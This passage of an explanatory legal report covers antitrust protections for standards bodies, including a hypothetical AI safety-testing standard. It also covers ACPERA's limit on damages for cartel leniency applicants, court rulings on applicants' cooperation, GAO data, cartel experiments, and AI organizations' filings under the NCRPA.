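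### Procedure as a substitute for quality

The five attributes do not address a standard's technical merit, and antitrust law rarely does either. Topic describes courts that require proof of a manipulated process and avoid judging technical merit. One federal appeals court said that a decision based on "insufficient facts or illogical conclusions" is not a sound basis for antitrust liability. The Justice Department took the same position in 2002, when it reviewed a welding society's plan for a standard on robotic equipment and declined to consider whether one standard was better than another.

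This makes sense for antitrust purposes, because the usual injury is the biased exclusion of a competitor. Five reviewers might well have stopped Hardin's letter. But interested companies can still exploit an open process. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit and their allies brought 230 new members into the NFPA to vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The Supreme Court later held that their conduct was not immune from antitrust law.

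Procedure is much weaker evidence of safety. A committee can hear everyone, resolve every objection and still adopt a test that misses the danger, because nobody present knows how to measure the danger or because they all prefer a cheap test. ANSI audits its accredited bodies at least once every five years, but its witness told Congress that ANSI has no part in the substance of a standard. It will consider evidence that a proposed standard is contrary to the public interest, but somebody has to bring that evidence. The boiler code has support beyond procedure. Its 800 or so volunteers include users and enforcement authorities as well as manufacturers, and they revise it continuously as materials and technology change.

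### AI safety standards

Suppose an open organization of AI developers, business customers, academics and public agencies writes a standard for testing models for dangerous abilities before release. It has an appeals process and files within 90 days, stating that it will also assess models against the standard. A small developer fails the assessment and sues, claiming that larger rivals designed the tests around their own models. If the claim succeeds, the organization owes single damages plus interest, while the rivals who sat on the committee owe treble damages.

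The Act would not protect a private group of leading developers that wrote the same standard in closed meetings. It also would not cover an agreement among developers to withhold any model that fails the standard, because that is the companies' own conduct, even if they were responding to the standard. Nor would it cover a separate audit firm that tests models against the standard, because the Act covers conformity assessment only when a standards organization does it. This limit matters because an organization that wants its standard widely used may leave the testing to outside auditors.

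The Act's protections apply only to antitrust claims. If a certified model injures somebody, the victim would sue for negligence or another tort, and the Act would not reduce the award against the developer, the auditor or the standards organization. ANSI's witness said in 2003 that plaintiffs had named ANSI in several tort suits but, as far as the witness knew, in no antitrust suit. The developer also gains nothing under the Act from meeting even a demanding standard, because Congress rewarded only the organizations that write standards.

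## Cartel members who confess: the damages limit in ACPERA

Congress passed ACPERA in June 2004, in the same law as the SDOAA. ACPERA reduces the damages owed by companies that have confessed to a cartel. These companies must also help their victims sue, and a judge decides whether they have helped enough. Joint ventures and standards bodies, by contrast, file a notice before anyone has accused them of anything, and most have probably done nothing wrong.

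### How leniency works

The Antitrust Division has had a leniency policy since the 1970s and rewrote it in 1993, according to the American Antitrust Institute (2019), a nonprofit that promotes competition. The first cartel member to confess escapes criminal prosecution, as do its executives who cooperate. *Observations from the Field* (Hausfeld, Lehmann and Jones, 2009) lists the other conditions of the 1993 policy. The company must have promptly stopped taking part after discovering the violation, and it must cooperate fully with investigators and compensate victims where possible. It cannot have started or led the cartel, or coerced others into joining.

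Only one company can be first, so the Division lets a company reserve its place with a marker before it has all the facts. ACPERA's 2010 text, which Collins reprints in *Criminal Price Fixing Prosecutions*, defined a marker as an assurance that the Division will consider no other company for a limited period while the first one completes its application. The company then receives a conditional letter, in which the Division promises not to prosecute if the company keeps cooperating, and eventually a final letter. Under guidance that the Division issued in April 2022, a company needs a concrete plan for paying its victims to get the conditional letter, and must have paid them to get the final one, as Williams and Raghunandan (2022) explain in *US DOJ gives important new guidance for antitrust leniency*. The guidance makes narrow exceptions, for example where a bankruptcy court has forbidden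 the payment.

Before 2004, leniency gave no protection against the treble-damages suits that almost always follow a confession. The Antitrust Division could waive fines but not customers' right to damages, so a company that confessed risked lawsuits it might never have faced if it had kept quiet.

Congress dealt with this through ACPERA, which encouraged confession by offering leniency applicants a limit on their civil damages and raising the maximum criminal penalties. The maximum fine rose from $10 million to $100 million for a company and from $350,000 to $1 million for an individual. The maximum prison term rose from three years to ten.

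### What the applicant gets and what it owes

Section 213 of ACPERA sets the limit. Under the current text, in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a victim can recover from the applicant only the part of the victim's actual damages "attributable to the commerce done by the applicant" in the affected goods or services. The limit applies to claims under the Sherman Act and similar state laws. Anything the victim collects from the applicant's cooperating executives counts toward it.

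In exchange, the applicant must do three things for the people suing it:

- Give them a full account of every fact it knows that is potentially relevant to their case.
- Hand over every potentially relevant document or other item it possesses or controls, wherever that is.
- Use its best efforts to make cooperating executives and employees available for interviews, depositions and testimony.

Those individuals must answer every question completely and truthfully, without shielding anyone or falsely accusing anyone.

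The judge in the civil case decides whether this cooperation was "satisfactory", after hearing from the victims. The Division decides on criminal immunity separately, so a company can satisfy the prosecutors and still lose the limit on damages.

Before 2010, the Act required judges to consider how promptly the applicant had cooperated only if it first approached the Division after victims had sued. Congress amended the Act that year to require them to consider timeliness in every case. The Division often asks the civil court to pause the exchange of evidence while the Division finishes a criminal investigation. When the pause ends, the applicant must supply whatever the pause had blocked "without unreasonable delay".

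The limit does not apply when a state or city sues over its own losses, so a city that overpaid a cartel for water pipes could still seek three times the whole overcharge from the applicant. As worded, the exclusion does not include suits that a state brings on behalf of its residents, so the limit would apply to those. Victims also keep their ordinary right to attorney's fees and costs. Unlike the NCRPA, ACPERA adds no interest from the date of injury.

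Plaintiffs might try to avoid the limit by suing under a different law. Morning Star, a tomato company, and its co-plaintiffs accused Ingomar, a leniency applicant, of antitrust violations and of racketeering, for which federal law also provides treble damages. In *The Morning Star Packing Company v. S.K. Foods, L.P.*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in June 2015 that ACPERA's limit covered all the claims. The judge reasoned that the Act applies to any civil action alleging a Sherman Act violation, even if it also makes other claims. The judge did not yet decide whether Ingomar had cooperated enough to qualify.

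Congress first enacted ACPERA for five years, then extended it by one year and later by ten. It lapsed in June 2020. Congress revived it on October 1 of that year, made it permanent, and also covered companies that had received a marker or a leniency agreement during the gap.

### How much the limit is worth

Suppose a cartel causes its customers a loss of $100 million, proportional to sales, and the leniency applicant made 20 percent of the sales. The applicant could owe the whole trebled loss, $300 million, under the ordinary rules, but owes at most $20 million under ACPERA.

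Detrebling accounts for only part of that reduction, as this table of the applicant's maximum exposure shows:

| | Liable for the whole cartel's sales | Liable for its own sales only |
|---|---|---|
| Treble damages | $300 million | $60 million |
| Single damages | $100 million | $20 million |

Detrebling alone would save the applicant $200 million, and ending joint and several liability alone would save it $240 million. In general, an applicant's exposure falls from 3*L* to *sL*, where *s* is its share of the sales and *L* is the total loss. Detrebling alone would leave it owing *L*. Ending joint and several liability alone would leave it owing 3*sL*, which is less than *L* if the applicant made less than a third of the sales. So for most members of a large cartel, escaping liability for the other members' sales is worth more than detrebling.

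The victims can still claim the full $300 million. ACPERA leaves the other members jointly and severally liable for three times the entire loss, including the loss on the applicant's sales. If the applicant pays $20 million, the others owe the remaining $280 million and have no right to make the applicant contribute.

But if the others can pay only $50 million between them, the victims recover $70 million, which is $30 million less than they lost. Without ACPERA they could have collected the rest from the applicant.

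Courts have not settled some questions that could substantially change the $20 million figure. Arguello, a defense lawyer who has represented applicants in some of these disputes, describes several in *A Report from the Trenches on the Litigation Hazards of ACPERA* (2021). The first concerns buyers who resell. A distributor that overpays a cartel by $1 million may raise its own prices and recover $900,000 from its customers. Federal law generally still lets it claim the full $1 million, trebled, under the Supreme Court precedent *Hanover Shoe*. Arguello argues that ACPERA's phrase "actual damages" should limit the applicant's liability to the $100,000 the distributor lost. In a 2013 trial over price fixing in flat-panel screens, Best Buy asked for $770 million, but the jury found that it had passed on the vast majority of the added cost and awarded $7.5 million, as the law firm Weil, Gotshal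 & Manges reported in *Cartel Watch* (2013). However, the ordinary damages statute also refers to damages that the plaintiff "sustained", and the Supreme Court ignored resales despite that wording. A judge could easily read "actual" to mean only "not trebled".

Another open question is how to treat settlements. If the other cartel members in the example settle for $150 million before trial, the applicant could argue that this more than covers its $20 million, so it owes nothing. The victims would reply that they are still far short of $300 million. No applicant had gone to trial by early 2021, so no judge had needed to decide the question.

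Arguello also doubts that the limit is worth as much as the arithmetic suggests. Most large antitrust cases settle before trial, and defendants without ACPERA's protection typically pay a fraction of their own single damages. In the example, a member with 20 percent of the sales might settle for less than $20 million whether or not it had confessed. The limit would then mainly protect the member from larger damages at trial and strengthen its position in settlement talks.

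### The auto-lights case

Judges have rarely decided whether an applicant's cooperation was good enough. The most detailed ruling came in August 2013 from Judge George Wu, of the federal district court in Los Angeles, in *In re Aftermarket Automotive Lighting Products Antitrust Litigation*. Three manufacturers and four distributors of replacement car lights had allegedly fixed prices and divided up customers. TYC Brother Industrial, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and Genera, its American distributor, had obtained leniency from the Division and wanted ACPERA's limit on damages in the civil case. Companies that had bought lights directly from the alleged cartel asked the judge to rule that TYC and Genera had forfeited it.

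According to Williams and Castillo, who write from the plaintiffs' side, TYC and Genera pointed to seven witness depositions in the United States and Taiwan and the voluntary appearance of a former employee. Their lawyers had given nine proffers, which are summaries of what witnesses and documents would show. The companies had produced 13 years of sales data and 50,000 pages of documents, 2,000 of them translated from Chinese. They had also offered informal interviews with some witnesses, and they attributed any delay to pauses the Division had requested.

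They had left out the cartel's start date. They knew of a 1999 price-fixing agreement with another defendant but did not mention it at their first proffer in 2010. They had given the start date to the Division, Weil, Gotshal & Manges note. By the time the buyers learned of the agreement, it was too late to add it to their complaint. The omission could cost the buyers a significant amount of money, because a cartel that started earlier overcharged its customers for longer.

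TYC and Genera replied that they had been unable to verify the information. Wu rejected this argument because the Act requires an applicant to disclose *potentially* relevant facts. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner had told the House in 2004 that Congress chose those words to prevent a "parsimonious view" of what victims should receive. Wu also found that the pauses were too narrow to stop the companies from cooperating.

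Judge Wu considered the five years as a whole, without going through every disputed item, and concluded that the companies had done little more than discovery requires of every defendant. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must answer the other's requests for evidence. ACPERA requires more because buyers may not know what to request. They are unlikely to ask about a 1999 agreement they have never heard of, but an applicant that owes them a full account has to volunteer it.

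The ruling exposed TYC and Genera to treble damages if they lost at trial. Four months later they agreed to settle for $25 million, as Law360 reported in *Aftermarket Automotive Lighting Products Antitrust Litigation*. The settlement alone does not show how much, if anything, losing the damages limit cost them, because the limit would have depended on their sales and the size of the overcharge.

Stueve Siegel Hanson, the law firm that won the case for the buyers, concluded in *Successful Argument Invalidates ACPERA Protection* (2013) that applicants must disclose everything they know very early in the case. The decision also supports a narrower reading, because the companies had withheld an important fact that they had already given to prosecutors, and this had harmed the buyers. On that reading, an applicant that is merely slow to hand over a minor document would not necessarily lose its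 protection.

### When cooperation must start and when the judge decides

An applicant can delay cooperating because nobody can force it to start. In 2009 buyers of flat-panel screens had been suing for more than two years without knowing which defendant was the leniency applicant. The Division would confirm only that there was one. The buyers said it was Samsung, which neither confirmed nor denied it. The buyers asked the judge to order the applicant to identify itself and cooperate, or else give up the damages limit.

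Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to compel cooperation in *In re TFT-LCD (Flat Panel) Antitrust Litigation* (2009). Nothing in ACPERA authorized a court to do so, and the wording suggested that judges should assess cooperation when they determine liability and damages. Illston accepted that cooperation loses value with time, since the buyers were about to pay for discovery that early help could have made partly unnecessary. An applicant that waited would have to account for the delay when it claimed the limit on damages.

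The 2010 amendment strengthened that warning, but it gave judges no power to compel cooperation and set no deadline. Judges have also disagreed about when to rule. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. Micron Technology, Inc.* (2011), another case from Illston's court, Judge Phyllis Hamilton held that the decision should come near the end of the litigation. Two years later, Wu decided before trial. The judge in *Morning Star* returned to Illston's view on eligibility, but not on the scope of the limit.

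An early ruling helps both sides settle, because they learn whether the applicant's maximum exposure is $20 million or $300 million. But the applicant may not have finished cooperating when the court rules. In *In re Sulfuric Acid Antitrust Litigation*, the plaintiffs agreed to support an early finding of satisfactory cooperation, and the court made that finding in July 2005 without explanation. The plaintiffs later complained that the applicant would not produce two employees for depositions. The court replied that the applicant did not have to be at their "beck and call", and that they could no longer criticize cooperation they had already endorsed.

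In large antitrust cases, it is also unclear which judge should assess the applicant's cooperation, because federal courts often gather related lawsuits before one judge for the preliminary stages and then send them back to their original courts for trial. In litigation over electronic components called capacitors, the judge handling the preliminary stages said he would make interim rulings on Panasonic's cooperation but never did. Arguello notes that even if he had, a trial judge elsewhere might have reopened the question.

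Arguello also cites a favorable decision from 2014, *Il Fornaio v. Lazzari Fuel*. Before the plaintiffs made any formal request, the applicant had given them the documents it gave the Division. It had also supplied accounting records, interviews and depositions. Together with the auto-lights case, this gives applicants a workable idea of what judges want, which is for them to share early what they gave prosecutors and leave out nothing important. But in 2022 Williams and Raghunandan still described judicial guidance as sparse, and they counted only *Sulfuric Acid* as a finding of satisfactory cooperation. The Division's guidance that year added that an applicant should not lose the damages limit for refusing a plaintiff's unreasonable requests. Judges do not have to follow that guidance, since the Act leaves the decision to them.

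### Whether applicants should owe their victims anything more

The leniency agreement requires the applicant to cooperate with the government, and ACPERA adds a second duty, to cooperate with the victims. Defense lawyers have long objected to this second duty. *The Case for Eliminating ACPERA's Supplemental Cooperation Requirement for Amnesty Applicants*, which Scarborough and Ballard wrote about seven years after the Act passed, makes the fullest version of their argument. It proposes giving every successful leniency applicant the damages limit automatically.

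Their central complaint is uncertainty, because a company has to decide whether to confess years before a judge decides whether its help was satisfactory. In the meantime it is a defendant in the same lawsuit, with legitimate arguments about whether buyers lost money or can sue as a class. Plaintiffs have claimed that merely opposing class certification, or joining a motion to dismiss, is a failure to cooperate. In the capacitors litigation they also objected when Panasonic disputed how far the conspiracy extended. At worst, the applicant gives the plaintiffs the evidence they need and then owes treble damages for the whole cartel, while the plaintiffs face no comparable risk.

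Even a small risk that the judge finds an applicant's cooperation unsatisfactory could make silence cheaper than confessing. Suppose that if the applicant with 20 percent of the sales stays silent, its customers have a 10 percent chance of discovering the cartel and winning. Its expected liability is 10 percent of $300 million, or $30 million. If confessing guaranteed the limit, the company would owe $20 million, so confessing would be cheaper. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the judge finds its cooperation unsatisfactory, its expected liability from confessing rises to $48 million, and silence is cheaper. On these assumptions, and counting only civil damages, the company would need to be about 96 percent sure of satisfying the judge before confessing became the cheaper choice.

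The calculation leaves out fines and prison, which are strong reasons to confess. It also assumes that a company without the limit would pay $300 million. If Arguello is right that defendants usually settle for a fraction of their own single damages, losing the limit costs much less than calculated, and uncertainty about it should deter fewer companies. The complaint is strongest in borderline cases, where the Division might never have prosecuted, so immunity is worth little, but private plaintiffs, who face a lower burden of proof, might still win.

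Scarborough and Ballard also argue that the second duty is redundant. The leniency agreement already requires the applicant to tell the government everything, and victims benefit from the resulting investigation and convictions. Before ACPERA, defendants often promised to help plaintiffs as part of a settlement, and a company that has settled can help freely because it no longer has a case to defend. If dropping the duty produced more confessions, victims as a group could benefit even if some received less help.

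The auto-lights case is a serious problem for the redundancy argument. TYC and Genera told the government the cartel's start date, but the buyers did not learn it in time to use it. Prosecutors have no duty to build the victims' civil case, and they often have reasons to keep evidence confidential. An applicant that had no duty to cooperate with the victims could cooperate fully with the Division while making the civil case as slow and expensive as possible.

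Plaintiffs' lawyers such as Hausfeld and colleagues describe the reduction in damages as something the applicant earns by agreeing to help civil litigants. Williams and Castillo, also plaintiffs' lawyers, accuse applicants of having "gamed the system" by giving late and partial help while trying to get the claims dismissed on technical grounds. They would prefer judges to rule early, so that applicants cannot withhold help in the hope that the case will fail first.

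The American Antitrust Institute took a similar position in 2019, when the Act was about to expire. It told the Justice Department that there was "no need to tamper with a salutary statute that is working", relying largely on GAO's interviews and application counts. It saw no systematic evidence that the proposed changes would keep the balance between encouraging confessions and compensating victims. The only addition it wanted was protection from retaliation for individuals who report cartels.

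Congress affirmed the duty to cooperate when it made ACPERA permanent in 2020. It left the cooperation requirements unchanged and described the law's purpose as encouraging violators to "cooperate fully with government prosecutors and private litigants". That settles the duty but doesn't clarify the standard for meeting it. The difficulty comes partly from the all-or-nothing reward. An applicant that supplies most of what it owes gets no partial discount, so a dispute over one withheld fact can decide whether it faces $20 million or $300 million.

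An applicant and the plaintiffs can reduce the risk by agreeing in writing on what help the applicant will give, with the plaintiffs promising not to challenge its claim to the limit. In 2008, rival lawyers in *In re Municipal Derivatives Antitrust Litigation* argued that plaintiffs' counsel had improperly given up their clients' treble damages by making such an agreement. The court approved it, noting that the plaintiffs could still recover treble damages from everyone else. Scarborough and Ballard doubt that these agreements help much, because both sides have reasons to keep the terms vague.

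A similar argument is under way in Europe. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has urged the government to give the first company to confess full immunity from private damages claims, because it thinks fear of those claims discourages confessions. Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026) reports that Jaspers, a European Commission official, opposed the idea at a conference in Brussels. Jaspers warned that it would restrict compensation for victims and could weaken the authorities' own cases, which often rely on evidence from several whistleblowers, not just the first.

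## Whether reduced damages brought more confessions

Congress expected ACPERA's limit on damages to lead more cartel members to confess to the Antitrust Division. It is hard to establish whether it did, partly because companies confess largely out of fear that another member will confess first, and the limit affects that fear only indirectly.

### The race to confess

A hypothetical cartel member would lose $100 million in fines and damages if caught, and it sees a 10 percent chance that the authorities will catch it without help. Silence has an expected cost of $10 million. Confessing first would spare the company the fine but end the cartel's profits and invite damages suits, at a cost of, say, $30 million. A company that trusts its partners therefore keeps quiet. If it sees a 50 percent chance that a partner will confess first, the expected cost of silence rises to $55 million. Confessing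 becomes cheaper than silence once the company puts the chance of betrayal above about 22 percent. Its partners can make the same calculation, so each has reason to suspect the others.

Spagnolo argues in *Divide et Impera* that leniency deters cartels by undermining this trust. In his analysis, the ideal program would pay the first member to confess the fines collected from all the others. Real programs only reduce or cancel penalties, but they can still destabilize a cartel because they protect a member that turns on the others. In an American investigation of chicken producers, Tyson received leniency while its rival Pilgrim's Pride pleaded guilty and paid $107 million, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era*.

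A damages limit makes confessing cheaper, but it works mainly by strengthening the effect of distrust that already exists. If the limit cuts the cost of confessing in the example from $30 million to $20 million, the company should confess once it sees an 11 percent chance that a partner will betray it. But a company that is certain of its partners' silence, or that has no partners, like an AI developer hiding a fault in its own model, still does better to say nothing, because silence costs it only $10 million.

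### The government's before-and-after count

When Congress renewed ACPERA in 2010, it ordered GAO to study the law's effects. GAO obtained the Antitrust Division's records from August 1993, when the current leniency program began, to September 2010. It compared the six fiscal years before ACPERA (1998 to 2003) with the six after it (2005 to 2010), leaving out 2004, the year Congress passed the law.

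| | Six years before | Six years after |
|---|---|---|
| All leniency applications | 78 | 81 |
| Successful applications | 54 | 56 |
| Successful: cartel unknown to the Division | 17 | 33 |
| Successful: cartel already known to the Division | 23 | 13 |
| Successful: applicant under investigation for a different cartel | 14 | 10 |

Division officials considered the total number of applications the most relevant sign of ACPERA's effect, and it barely changed. The totals obscure a sharp increase in annual applications, from an average of about 11 between 1998 and 2002 to 25 in 2003. Applications stayed at that level for two more years. The increase began too early for the Act to have caused it, and officials could not explain it.

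The 2005 applications are the best evidence that the damages limit changed anyone's behavior. Applicants withdrew, or the Division rejected, 19 of that year's 25 applications, 17 of them because there was no criminal violation. Officials told GAO that companies had rushed to report even borderline conduct, possibly to get the new civil relief, and two defense lawyers gave similar accounts. Applications with no crime to report then became less common, and none of those filed from 2008 to 2010 had been withdrawn or rejected when GAO reported. Officials attributed the change to wider use of markers and lawyers' growing experience of when to apply.

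The surge also makes the comparison depend on which years are included. Without 2003 and 2005, total applications still barely change, from 53 in the five earlier years to 56 in the five later ones, but successful applications rise from 38 to 50. This does not establish that ACPERA worked, because picking years after seeing the data is a poor way to test a law. But it does make "no change" a less secure conclusion than it appears from the overall totals.

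Reports of cartels that the Division knew nothing about nearly doubled, from 17 to 33. The Division values these most, since it might never have found the cartels otherwise. If ACPERA caused the increase, it did what Congress wanted even though total applications stayed flat. Officials said they were not certain what effect, if any, the Act had on these reports.

### Why the count cannot isolate the discount

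The same Act raised the maximum penalties, so even a clear jump in confessions would not show whether reduced damages or the higher maximums had caused it. Actual punishment also became harsher between the two periods. Total fines rose about 51 percent after inflation, the median jail sentence rose about 86 percent, and the share of defendants sentenced to jail rose from 44 to 74 percent. Division officials did not attribute either trend primarily to ACPERA. They said larger international cases had pushed up fines, and the Division could already negotiate fines above the old $10 million maximum under a separate law that allows up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. For jail terms, they also pointed to better cooperation with foreign governments, tougher judges, and the Division's decision to stop agreeing to sentences without jail.

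Meanwhile, other countries were adopting their own leniency programs. A company that sold in several countries could now confess in all of them at once, and had to worry that another cartel member would confess abroad first. The head of the Division's criminal enforcement thought this might have increased reports, especially of previously unknown cartels. Recessions also affect the number of confessions, because companies are more likely to form cartels when business is bad.

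The number of confessions is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how many cartels there were. If ACPERA deterred companies from forming cartels, there would have been fewer to report, and a flat number of confessions could mean that a larger share of them confessed. It could also mean that ACPERA had no effect. GAO concluded that it could not causally link the changes to ACPERA.

GAO also interviewed 15 defense lawyers who had represented 18 of the 25 leniency applicants it identified as having made their status public. Fourteen of the 18 had applied before ACPERA and four afterwards. The lawyers for all 18 said that prison or corporate fines had mattered most. Lawyers for nine of the 14 earlier applicants called the threat of treble damages and joint and several liability slightly or moderately important. Lawyers for all four later applicants said that relief from that threat had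 helped persuade their clients to apply, but less than the criminal penalties had.

These answers fit the leniency program's design, since it can remove criminal penalties entirely, whereas ACPERA only reduces civil damages. But GAO interviewed only lawyers for companies that had confessed. The sample therefore excluded any company that kept quiet for fear of damages suits, the kind ACPERA was meant to persuade. With only four applicants from after the Act, the interviews can support the lawyers' ranking of motives but provide little evidence of how many extra confessions the damages limit produced. GAO cautioned that the sample did not represent all applicants.

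There is better evidence that the cooperation requirement helped victims. GAO interviewed ten plaintiffs' lawyers about 17 civil cases. They called the applicant's information greatly valuable in 12 cases, and in ten they said it had reduced the burden of discovery by outlining the conspiracy for them. In the 14 cases that produced settlements with other cartel members, the lawyers thought the applicant's help had raised the amount in six and made no difference in four. Early help became more important after 2007, when the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to put more facts in their complaints, which they file before discovery. Plaintiffs' lawyers have an interest in praising a law that helps them, but their account suggests that ACPERA can benefit victims even if it doesn't bring more confessions.

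### Damages suits as a reason to confess

Economists have modeled how private damages affect leniency programs. A company that confesses is an attractive target for a lawsuit because victims may be able to use the evidence it gave the authorities, and because it usually accepts the official finding that a cartel existed while the other members appeal. Under joint and several liability, victims can sue it alone for the whole loss.

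Buccirossi, Marvao and Spagnolo (2020), in *Leniency and Damages*, argue that the law creates this conflict between leniency and damages suits and could remove it. Their proposal, summarized in VoxEU's *Leniency, damages, and EU competition policy*, is to minimize or even eliminate the first confessor's civil liability and give victims full access to the authorities' files, including the confession. Damages suits would then raise the cost of staying silent without raising the cost of confessing, so making it easier for victims to sue would give cartel members more reason to confess first. Treble damages for the other cartel members would strengthen the effect. Victims would still recover their losses if those members could pay.

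ACPERA already does most of what the economists propose. In the earlier example of a $100 million cartel, it lowers the confessor's maximum exposure from $300 million to $20 million, so full civil immunity would add little. Most of the theoretical benefit comes from protecting the confessor while leaving its partners exposed, as ACPERA does. The cooperation requirement also gives victims much of the evidence the economists want them to have.

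European law goes less far. Under a 2014 directive, the first confessor owes compensation mainly to its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers, and must pay other victims only if the remaining cartel members cannot. But those members also owe single damages, and victims cannot obtain the confession. Hungary previously had a rule close to the economists' ideal, under which the first confessor paid only if the others could not.

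### Two laboratory tests

In a laboratory, researchers can count the cartels that go undetected, which they can't do in the real world. *The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity* (Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which German students acted as sellers in groups of three. Each seller chose a price from 101 to 110, and only the cheapest made a sale. If all three agreed to discuss prices, they formed a cartel, which the authorities had a 15 percent chance of detecting in each round. A member could also report the cartel, and the first to do so paid no fine.

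The students in the main version played ten rounds with fines alone, then at least ten more in which a detected cartel would almost certainly owe damages too. The damages were 60 percent of the overcharge for every round the cartel had lasted, split equally among its members, including any that had confessed. Some groups could exchange only proposed prices, while others could chat freely.

Damages reduced the share of rounds in which a cartel existed from 23.8 to 6.3 percent in the price-only groups, where students could only propose prices, and from 32.5 to 16.3 percent in the chat groups. They also seemed to discourage confession. Reporting fell from 46 to 30 percent of opportunities in the price-only groups and from 10 percent to none in the chat groups, although so few cartels formed that these declines may be due to chance. Average prices fell by about one unit in the price-only groups.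 They rose by about the same amount in the chat groups because students who had agreed on a high price could keep charging it without talking again, though this rise may also be due to chance.

Bodnar and colleagues then tested the theorists' remedy on another 48 students, who could communicate only by exchanging proposed prices. When the first confessor owed no damages and the other two cartel members paid them all, the reporting rate rose from 43 to 69 percent. The effect is large, but it again comes from a small number of cartels.

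*Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* (Brisset and Peterlé, 2025) reports partly contrary results from an experiment with 118 students in France. The students played in pairs and could chat freely. Each round had a 20 percent chance of an investigation, which uncovered a cartel three times out of four if neither member confessed. Unlike the German students, these students could confess after learning that an investigation had begun, in return for a reduced fine. The pairs played under one of four rules about who paid damages.

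| Who pays damages | Pairs with a cartel, first ten rounds | Members who confessed, first twenty rounds | Members who confessed when under investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 26.5% | 30.1% | 50.0% |
| Both members equally | 48.3% | 11.0% | 23.8% |
| Only the member that did not confess | 59.2% | 13.0% | 20.6% |
| A public fund pays the confessor's share | 35.0% | 17.9% | 30.8% |

Damages therefore made cartels more common in this experiment, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers suggest that students trusted their partners more when confessing was expensive. Making the silent partner pay all the damages did not restore confessions either. The fund did somewhat better, and with it cartels formed about as often as they did without damages.

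Theory offers a simple explanation for why the shift failed. When an investigation begins, both members can confess. If they do, each has an even chance of counting as first and paying nothing, or counting as second and paying all the damages. On average, that costs a member the same as splitting the damages. Protection from damages is worth most to a company that is confident it will report first. In the German experiment, only a member that had undercut the agreed price had a financial reason to report, so it could expect to be first and avoid paying.

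It is harder to explain why damages reduced cartel formation in the German experiment but increased it in the French one. Brisset and Peterlé suggest that their use of free chat explains the difference, but cartels also became rarer in the German chat groups. Another possibility is the order of play. Every German chat group played without damages first, and some agreed early to keep prices high and never talk again, so they had less need of a formal cartel once damages were introduced. The German researchers reversed the order only for price-only groups, where cartels were again rarer under damages. The French figures on cartel formation come from the first ten rounds, before any pair had played under another rule.

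Neither experiment reproduced ACPERA. None of the rules combined single damages on the confessor's own sales with treble damages for everyone else, and no confessor had to help victims prove their case. The players were students who took home an average of about €13 in Germany and €25 in France, and none risked prison, which the lawyers GAO interviewed ranked among their clients' main concerns. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that making a confessor pay damages tends to discourage confession, but their results differ on whether moving those damages to its partners solves the problem.

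### Fewer applications, and a new competitor in the race

In April 2019 the Antitrust Division held a public roundtable on whether the law was working. By then lawyers in the United States and Europe were reporting fewer leniency applications, which they commonly blamed on the growth of damages suits and the expense of applying to many countries' authorities at once. GAO's counts cannot be used to confirm an American decline because they stop in 2010. Successful applications fell from 15 to 4 that year, but one year of decline is not enough to establish a trend.

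In Europe, companies that confess to a cartel can avoid fines and still face large damages claims. Lufthansa received full immunity from fines for exposing an air-cargo cartel, but the German railway company Deutsche Bahn then sued for €1.76 billion, more than twice the €776 million in fines that the European Commission eventually imposed on the cartel's members. The truck maker MAN also escaped a fine by confessing first, but has faced damages awards in Spain. Bodnar and colleagues note that the Commission's cartel decisions declined at about the time Europe made damages suits easier. They do not claim that one caused the other, since the figures omit undetected cartels.

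American policy has since given more attention to individuals. In 2011, an employee who lost a job for reporting a cartel had no civil remedy. GAO interviewed 21 antitrust lawyers and academics, and all 16 who took a position supported protecting such employees. Congress did so in December 2020 through the Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act, which lets employees seek reinstatement and back pay. Nine of GAO's interviewees said that paying informants could improve detection and deterrence, while 11 said it could hinder the Division's enforcement.

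The Division began offering rewards to informants in July 2025. Its acting head of criminal enforcement, Daniel Glad, described the program in a March 2026 speech (Glad, in *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*). Someone who volunteers original information that leads to at least $1 million in criminal fines or other recoveries can normally expect 15 to 30 percent of the money collected. The crime must affect the postal service, but mailing car titles was enough in the first successful case, in which an informant received $1 million in January 2026 for exposing bid rigging in online used-car auctions.

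Defense lawyers had objected that a jury may distrust a witness who profits from a conviction. Glad replied that leniency applicants have always testified with equally strong incentives, and that prosecutors back up their testimony with documents and other evidence. Glad also reported a surge in submissions but gave no figure, and one award is not enough to judge the program by.

Because of the rewards, a company seeking leniency now has to report before its own employees do, as well as before its partners. An employee deciding whether to report does not weigh the company's exposure to damages, and may gain from a report that costs the employer hundreds of millions of dollars. If the employee reports first, the company may lose its chance of leniency, and with it ACPERA's limit on damages. The program can therefore make that limit more effective without changing its terms, because waiting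 becomes riskier for the company.

Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Glad urged companies to request a marker at the first sign of wrongdoing, before finishing an internal investigation. Glad was discussing pricing software, where engineers, salespeople and outside vendors may each know part of what happened and any of them could report it. Companies that follow this advice will sometimes find that they have nothing criminal to confess, as most of the applicants did in 2005, so a rise in markers would be weak evidence that more cartels were being uncovered.

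## AI companies' safety cooperation and antitrust damages

AI developers can already use the NCRPA, the joint-venture statute, to limit antitrust damages from some of their safety work, and a few AI organizations have registered under it.

### AI organizations that have filed

MLCommons, an industry association, builds benchmarks for AI systems, including safety tests. It first notified the government in September 2020. In January 2026 it reported that five companies and 13 individuals had joined and two companies had left, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026). It had filed updates at least five times in the previous fourteen months, roughly every three months, which is consistent with the Act's 90-day deadline for reporting new members.

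An earlier Department of Justice notice (2025) shows that the government took 95 days to publish notice of MLCommons's December 2024 filing, although the Act allows 30. The delay should not have harmed MLCommons, because protection begins when the 30 days run out.

The January 2026 notice and the Department of Justice notice of August 2025 update MLCommons's membership, but they report no change in its planned work and don't mention safety tests. A developer that lost sales after a poor safety score could therefore argue that the test falls outside the activities MLCommons has disclosed over the years. If a judge agreed, treble damages would apply, even if MLCommons had kept its membership list up to date.

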